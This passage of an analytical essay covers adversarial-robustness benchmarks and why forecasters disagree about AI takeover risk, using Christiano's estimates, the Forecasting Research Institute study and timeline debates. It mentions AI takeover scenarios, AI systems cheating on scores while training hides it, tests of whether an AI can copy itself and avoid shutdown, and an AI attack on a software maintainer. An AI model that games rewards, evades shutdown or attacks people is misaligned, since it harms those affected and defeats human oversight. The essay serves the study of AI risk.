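Goodfellow was also among the authors of a guide to testing defences that appeared the following year. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list three reasons for such tests, and only the first requires a real attacker:

- Someone may attack the system, for example to get malware past a detector.
- A deliberate search can reveal failures that are too rare for random testing to find.
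- Adversarial examples reveal a difference between machines and people. A classifier can beat humans on ordinary images and do no better than guessing on images that an attacker has slightly altered.

The second reason is close to Redwood's and ARC's. An image that confuses a self-driving car endangers its passengers whether bad luck or an enemy produced it. If a capable attacker searches hard for a failure and finds none, random events are unlikely to cause one either. But, as with the jailbreaks that Pope discussed, finding a failure doesn't show how often it would occur by chance.

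Carlini and colleagues accept that the rule about small changes is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats perfectly. They defend it as a useful exercise because its precision lets researchers compare defences. They also argue that a classifier that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, although withstanding them doesn't show that it will resist other attacks.

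Gilmer and his co-authors would accept much of this. They suggest that researchers present work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Their own test shows why the distinction matters. A leading defence for handwritten digit recognition had survived many attempts to break it under the usual rules, but it failed completely when they altered the background and left the digit readable. Its inventors had never claimed that it would withstand such changes. By the standard in the 2019 guide, such a result can show that a defence is of limited practical use without refuting its inventors' claims.

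### Accuracy with and without an attacker

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well defences do under these rules. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and ships. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The top model labels 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. An undefended model on the same list labels 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly and 0.0% under attack.

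This is real progress, since a prominent defence from 2018 scores only 44.04% under attack. But the top model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. After years of research on this small, artificial problem, an attacker can still fool the best listed defence on more than a quarter of the pictures.

The undefended model on the leaderboard is also a weak baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with the best undefended ones. In the table, the defended models' scores on CIFAR-10 and the harder, 100-category CIFAR-100 come from RobustBench, and the other figures come from Bunzel.

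| Benchmark | Best undefended model, ordinary images | Leading defended model, ordinary images | Leading defended model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.08% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, with half the permitted change) | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Part of the gap on ordinary images comes from differences in design. On average, the defended models for CIFAR-10 scored 12.0 percentage points below the best undefended model but 7.6 points below undefended models of the same or a similar design.

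Goodfellow's advice makes it possible to use such figures to choose between models. As with the defence that Carlini broke, overall accuracy depends on the share of pictures that attackers supply. The defended model for CIFAR-10 does better than the undefended one on the leaderboard once that share exceeds about 1.5%. The threshold is about 7.3% against the best undefended model, assuming that it too would get everything wrong under attack. This expected-loss calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad.

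The scores under attack are optimistic estimates of worst-case robustness. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a strong attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise warns that a test with a fixed attacker is relevant only if that attacker can be expected to find the failures that exist. A score from a strong attacker who knows everything about the model can still be a cautious estimate of how the model would do against weaker attackers.

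The second model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 75.28% on the standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design cut this to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, had already invited outsiders to submit adapted attacks so that new defences don't become good only at passing the standard test.

A proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack. One model from 2020 provably resists every permitted change on 32.24% of the pictures, and the attacks lowered its accuracy only to 32.64%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures. But it labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, so few people would want to use it, even though its worst-case accuracy is known more precisely than that of the top-ranked model.

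### Passing a test and being fit for use

Suppose a regulator had turned Redwood's measurements into a deployment criterion. If filters could miss at most 0.1% of injuries in a random sample, the first classifier would have passed before any adversarial training. If adversarial training had to double the time needed to find a failure, the last classifier would have passed, and neither rule would have caught the passage with the gruesome death.

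The opposite mistake would be to judge the project by the standard for deployment. By that standard, it would have failed as soon as the filter missed one injury, and nobody would have had a reason to study why the attacks kept working. Christiano wanted AI companies to build large teams that search for failures before release, and experience from projects like Redwood's could help them do it well. He expected such teams to make it harder for a model to deceive its developers, but he didn't think a model could be trusted just because the teams found no failures.

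Research on adversarial examples gives more support for using worst-case tests to raise doubts about a system than for using them to approve one. If the argument in the 2019 guide is right, a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers who face fewer restrictions. That is a good reason not to rely on the classifier alone where somebody has an incentive to fool it, though not always a reason to keep the whole system out of use. A phone that recognizes its owner's face can also measure the face's depth, and a voice assistant can announce each command it receives. A deployment criterion has to cover these protections as well as the classifier, which is the only part a leaderboard scores.

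Gilmer and his co-authors were right to ask that papers promising security describe a plausible attacker. They don't ask this of all research, which would go too far. The researchers who first found adversarial examples weren't trying to secure anything, and a rule that every experiment must match a real threat would have given them no reason to continue. Matching a real threat becomes essential when somebody wants to use a defence. A score of 73.71% applies to attackers who change each colour value by at most 8 steps, and whoever deploys the classifier has to find out whether the real attackers will stay within that limit.

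## How much of the disagreement comes from mixing the two uses

Someone who hears that a researcher rejected a training method, or that a company refused to release a model, may conclude too quickly that the researcher or company expects a disaster. If many people do this, optimists and pessimists about AI will look further apart than they are. This mistake certainly happens, but it is much less clear that it explains a large part of the disagreement, because some very large gaps between risk estimates remain when everyone answers the same carefully worded question.

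### Ana, Ben and Cal

Suppose three people are deciding whether to release the same AI system. Each has estimated the probability that releasing it would lead to an AI takeover within ten years, where a takeover means that AI systems gain control humans cannot take back. Each also has a limit on the risk they will accept.

| | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
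| Ana | 5% | 1% | Refuse |
| Ben | 5% | 10% | Release |
| Cal | 60% | 10% | Refuse |

Ana and Ben agree about the danger but make opposite decisions. Ana and Cal make the same decision, although Cal's estimate is twelve times as high as Ana's.

Suppose Ben knows what Ana decided but not why. He would refuse only if the risk were above 10%, so he assumes she puts it above 10%. Ana can make the same mistake about Ben. She would release the system only if the risk were at most 1%, so she assumes he puts it at 1% or less. A listener who believed both of them would think their estimates were at least nine percentage points apart, although they are identical.

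Ben then shows Ana evidence that the risk is only about 5%. She agrees with all of it and still refuses to release the system, which seems stubborn to him. They would get further by arguing about whether the limit should be 1% or 10%. Ben's evidence would be more useful to Cal, who would release the system if convinced that the risk was 5%.

The limits may themselves depend on facts. Perhaps Ben believes that a careless rival will release a system with a 12% risk unless this one is released. He then thinks release would reduce the risk from 12% to 5%. If Ana doesn't expect the rival to do this, they disagree about the facts after all, but about competition between companies rather than how dangerous this system is.

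Rejecting a method on paper is even weaker evidence of pessimism than refusing to release a system, because one plausible story of how the method could fail is enough to reject it. If Ana also does theoretical research, someone who saw only her long list of rejected methods could easily mistake her for a pessimist like Cal.

Part of the trouble is that "could it happen?" and "how likely is it?" sound alike. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates them with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because as many as four sides could have one. In an alternative to ordinary probability theory, these numbers are called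 "belief" and "plausibility". If each of the three uncertain sides had a 50% chance of having a star, the ordinary probability would be 2.5/6, or about 42%.

Two people who know the same things about the die can therefore give different probabilities, 17% and 67%. Someone looking for failure stories cares about the higher number, while a sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers will stay near the lower one. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk also comes more from ignorance than from chance.

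### Preventable but not unlikely

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a real misunderstanding of this sort in 2021, in the comments on *My research methodology*. The post originally called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that should be avoidable however the empirical facts turned out. Yudkowsky found this a bizarre description of what they both considered the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He worried that a newcomer would think it couldn't happen to an ordinary large model trained to produce outputs people rate highly. He also suspected that Christiano's way of talking made many people vastly underestimate how difficult Christiano thought alignment was.

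Here a worst-case research goal sounded like a low estimate of risk. Christiano meant that a good enough method should prevent the failure in every plausible case, not that the failure was improbable. He compared it to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer has started sending everything you type to a stranger. That failure is strange and extreme, and well-written software should rule it out completely, but in some sense it is also what happens by default if nobody takes precautions. He reworded the sentence because two people found it confusing.

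The new wording did not end the disagreement. Christiano denied that the default result of optimizing almost anything must also be the default result of real attempts to build useful AI. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed partly because he was much more hopeful about new alignment technology, which might remove 25–50% of the total risk. But he attributed more of the difference to his belief that "winging it" was much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

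If a pessimist puts the risk at 90%, removing 25–50% of that risk leaves 45–68%, so anyone who ends up near 20% must have another major reason for optimism. Christiano's was mostly a forecast that developers could get by for a while with improvised fixes. Yudkowsky disputes this forecast in his argument about the first critical try. They would disagree about it even if they used every term the same way.

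Another commenter tried to explain the difference with bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would fall down, but newly finished bridges almost always stay up because engineers don't choose designs at random. Someone replied that this depends on being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. This dispute is also about the state of engineering, not about words.

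The same discussion contains a more direct sign that people read failure stories as forecasts. Christiano had earlier published a failure story for a whole family of alignment methods, including one he had worked on for years, and had added that it did not reflect any growing pessimism about that method or about alignment overall. The researcher Wei Dai asked why he had written this only a month before publishing a different method. Christiano answered that he had meant to explain more clearly much the same hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier. He evidently expected some readers to take the clearer explanation as bad news.

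Christiano also mentioned a colleague at OpenAI who had never been as worried about these problems as he was, partly because the colleague wanted something good enough to work in practice while Christiano concentrated on the worst case. The difference in how worried they sounded therefore partly reflected their research methods, and didn't necessarily mean that they estimated the risk differently.

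Dai then asked what else Christiano would want before letting a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot of work before deploying an algorithm anywhere failure would be catastrophic. He wanted researchers to prove whatever key properties they can, search for inputs that cause failures, and measure how the system's behaviour changes with scale. They should also make the training process as bad as they can without breaking the assumptions of the safety argument, and check that the system still behaves well. He did not say what results would be good enough. He treated these demanding requirements for deployment as separate from his rule for rejecting methods on paper.

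### One person, many probabilities

Christiano has published more risk estimates than most researchers, so readers can check whether his numbers follow his method. In April 2023 he published a set of estimates that *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows as diagrams. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by even smarter systems that those AIs build.

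The probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete was 20%. According to the breakdown in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, 11 points of this came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. Adding another 15% for disasters that leave most people alive, such as a permanent dystopia, gave

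22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

as the probability that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

Fortune (2023) reported that in an interview around the same time, Christiano spoke of a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead, and of up to a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. So in the spring of 2023, people could correctly quote his risk estimate as 11%, 20%, 22%, 46% or 50%. A reader who saw only the 11% figure and another who saw only the 50% figure might have argued about whether he was an optimist, for reasons unrelated to the worst-case method.

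His 2026 estimates need the same care. The 20–30% figure in the table comes from his explanation of why he went back to ARC.

| Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No end date | 22% |
| 2026, on returning to ARC | Existing methods of alignment and control break down | Before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| 2026, on returning to ARC | AI takeover | No end date | Similar to the figure above |
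| November 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years, if development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |

The one-year figure is from podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where Christiano said the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The three-year figure is from his lectures in Toronto a week earlier. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" there if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow development, but he thought it would still be exceptionally high if they did.

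The two November figures are compatible. At a constant rate, a 10% annual risk adds up to about 27% over three years, while a 50% risk over three years requires about 21% a year. But Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) applies the larger figure only to that scenario.

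Other accounts were less careful. Mowshowitz (2026) opens *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* by mentioning the risk of a takeover within 6 to 12 months, then says there is a 50% chance of a disastrous end if we press ahead as fast as we can. He leaves out the three-year period, so a hurried reader could think Christiano expects even odds of disaster by next autumn. Wells's subheading reports Christiano as saying that AI will probably kill most of us. In the lecture, as Wells quotes it, Christiano says that an AI accident is the most likely way for most people in the room to die. That could be true even if the probability were 30%, as long as each other cause of death were less likely.

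It is harder to say exactly how much Christiano's estimates have risen, because no two of them share the same outcome, period and condition. But in 2023 he gave a 22% probability of a takeover at any time, and in November 2026 he gave nearly half that probability for the next twelve months alone. One of his reasons was the speed of recent progress, including hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

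Meanwhile, his research method stayed broadly the same, so it can't be what raised the estimates. In 2021 he was looking for methods that work in the worst case, and ARC still is. ARC's work is also aimed at a situation that he considers unlikely. He describes it as a backup plan for the 20–30% of cases in which existing methods break down, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This answers the second of Phuong's two questions, about where to focus one's efforts. He says the similarity between the 20–30% and his overall estimate of takeover is partly a coincidence. Developers could apply sound methods badly, or existing methods could fail and somebody could find another approach in time.

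Other researchers' estimates don't closely match their views on worst-case thinking either. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, put the probability of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40% in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He thought it quite plausible that rather mundane fixes, thorough checks and enough openness for outsiders to verify the results would be sufficient, so he wasn't assuming that the technical problem is as hard as it could be. But these measures would cost money and slow companies down, and he found it easy to imagine a manageable situation that people "brutally mismanaged".

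According to an EconoTimes headline, Alex Turner puts the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. If that is right, Turner, one of the sharpest critics of designs that need a flawless judge, now has a higher estimate than many people who use worst-case methods.

Is Greenblatt more optimistic than Christiano? To compare them, one would need to know how likely Christiano thinks it is that development continues at full speed. Suppose he gave this a probability of 50%, and put the three-year risk at 20% if development slows. His overall estimate would then be

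0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

which looks like Greenblatt's number but covers three years instead of fourteen. On these invented figures they would agree fairly well about whether a takeover will happen and disagree about when. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, whereas Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow.

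### Christiano's argument for a pause

In November 2026 Christiano also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. Coming from the best-known advocate of worst-case methods in alignment research, this could easily sound like a worst-case deployment criterion. The argument he gave is different. Put together from Patel's interview and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, it runs roughly as follows:

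1. There is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow.
2. During such rapid progress, the companies would quite likely become unable to control their systems, so they would need to slow down.
3. Their security is so weak that somebody could steal the models, or the methods for building them.
4. A thief could then race ahead, which would make it very costly for the companies to slow down.

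Conclusion: the companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them.

Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly 6 to 12. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He admitted that few people share his view.

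The argument for stopping now depends on how good the companies' security is and how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon. If the companies had excellent security, premise 3 would be false and this reason for stopping now would disappear, although a superintelligence would be just as dangerous in the worst case. If the chance of superintelligence within a year were one in a million, stopping would hardly be worthwhile. A worst-case criterion could still forbid the work in either case, because neither would show that the AI itself was safe.

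A critic who answers Christiano by saying that worst-case reasoning is paranoid misses his argument. Better replies would be that superintelligence is further away than he thinks, or that the companies can improve their security without stopping research. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI able to overthrow the government could be only months away, and that this is "plausible enough" to make finding out an urgent priority. He uses plausibility there as a reason to investigate, while the call for a pause also depends on the premises about control and theft.

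### Eight weeks of trying to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides the best quantitative evidence on why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people with very different estimates of that risk. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recruited through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

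Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year.

| Question | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
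| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that the dispute is mostly a misunderstanding. Everyone estimated the same outcome over the same period, and nobody had to infer an estimate from someone's research or from a decision about deployment. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, but their final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

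The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant should expect the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

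For at least half of the people in each group, there was a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In the study's illustration of this amount of information, a concerned participant starts at 25%, and the answer has a 20% chance of lowering that estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, the answer has an 80% chance of lowering the estimate to 0.41% and a 20% chance of raising it to 3.37%, which is still well below the concerned participant's starting point.

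The wording of the question still mattered a great deal. When the participants considered the next thousand years instead of the rest of this century, and included outcomes such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable, the two groups' medians were 30% and 40%. They disagreed more about timing. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period, and a danger in the 2040s calls for very different preparations from one in the 2700s.

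The study's main question also leaves out some outcomes that other people call catastrophes. An AI takeover would not count if billions of people lived on in a prosperous world they didn't control. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, takeovers that kill most humans make up only half of the total probability of takeover.

There is some evidence that people can disagree about the facts and still act alike, as Ana and Cal do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Another considered a 1% risk high. Someone who heard them ask for strict precautions could easily have assumed they were not sceptics.

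The study had few participants, selected because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts are in general. The estimates are also more than three years old. The sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. More demonstrations have occurred since, including Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, so some sceptics may now have higher estimates.

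Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Better explanations might therefore change some minds, but it may also be that people who are already worried read more about the subject.

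Neither study measured how often people mistake a research method or a deployment rule for a forecast. The forecasting study shows that a large disagreement can exist without this mistake, but not how much the mistake adds to disagreements elsewhere. A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to ask AI safety experts for their estimate of the probability of a defined catastrophe by a given date, the highest risk at which they would allow deployment, and a description of how they choose research projects. Researchers could then show other people only the second or third answer and ask them to guess the first. If the guesses were consistently too high for experts who use worst-case methods, the size of the error would show how much this mistake exaggerates the disagreement.

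### What is left when people define their terms

The most obvious remaining difference is about speed, and clearer definitions would resolve only part of it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by their AI "timelines", including the time until AI has taken over AI research, until humans can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Someone who says 2028 and someone who says 2035 may have the same expectations if the first means automated research and the second means a visible takeover.

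Timelines also lead to a confusion much like Ben's about Ana. Mowshowitz thinks AI able to take over AI research is less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, but says any plan that needs more time than that is a bad plan. He adds that a plan is also bad if it fails when progress takes longer. He is asking for plans that work across a wide range of dates, not predicting that the earliest date is the right one. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as what they expect to happen rather than as a possibility.

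*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the critique that called MIRI's case for extinction unfalsifiable. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about how likely it is that rapidly accelerating progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

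This disagreement resembles Ana and Cal's more than Ana and Ben's. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the facts, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They can still agree that a plan is needed because both probabilities are far above what they consider negligible. If the question were whether to stop AI development immediately, the difference between 20% and 50% might matter much more.

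People also disagree about how well humans will respond. Christiano's optimism in 2021 depended on improvised fixes working for long enough, and much of Greenblatt's pessimism comes from expecting companies and governments to handle a solvable problem badly. Six concerned participants in the forecasting study lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the greater attention policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore have very different risk estimates because one has more confidence in governments.

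They may also disagree about what counts as evidence. The concerned forecasters gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. In the August interview, Patel accepted that AI systems that cheat to get high scores could do enormous damage, but did not think it very likely that this would lead to a takeover. He expected society to react after the first serious disasters. Greenblatt thought it might, but described how companies could train away the visible cheating without fixing the underlying problem, making incidents rarer and more severe.

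Erdil and Kokotajlo ran into the same difficulty. Besides the speed of progress, they disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how relevant it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. To resolve this, they would need to know whether good behaviour in systems that humans can still control is evidence about systems that they can't. A more precise definition of "takeover" would not help with that.
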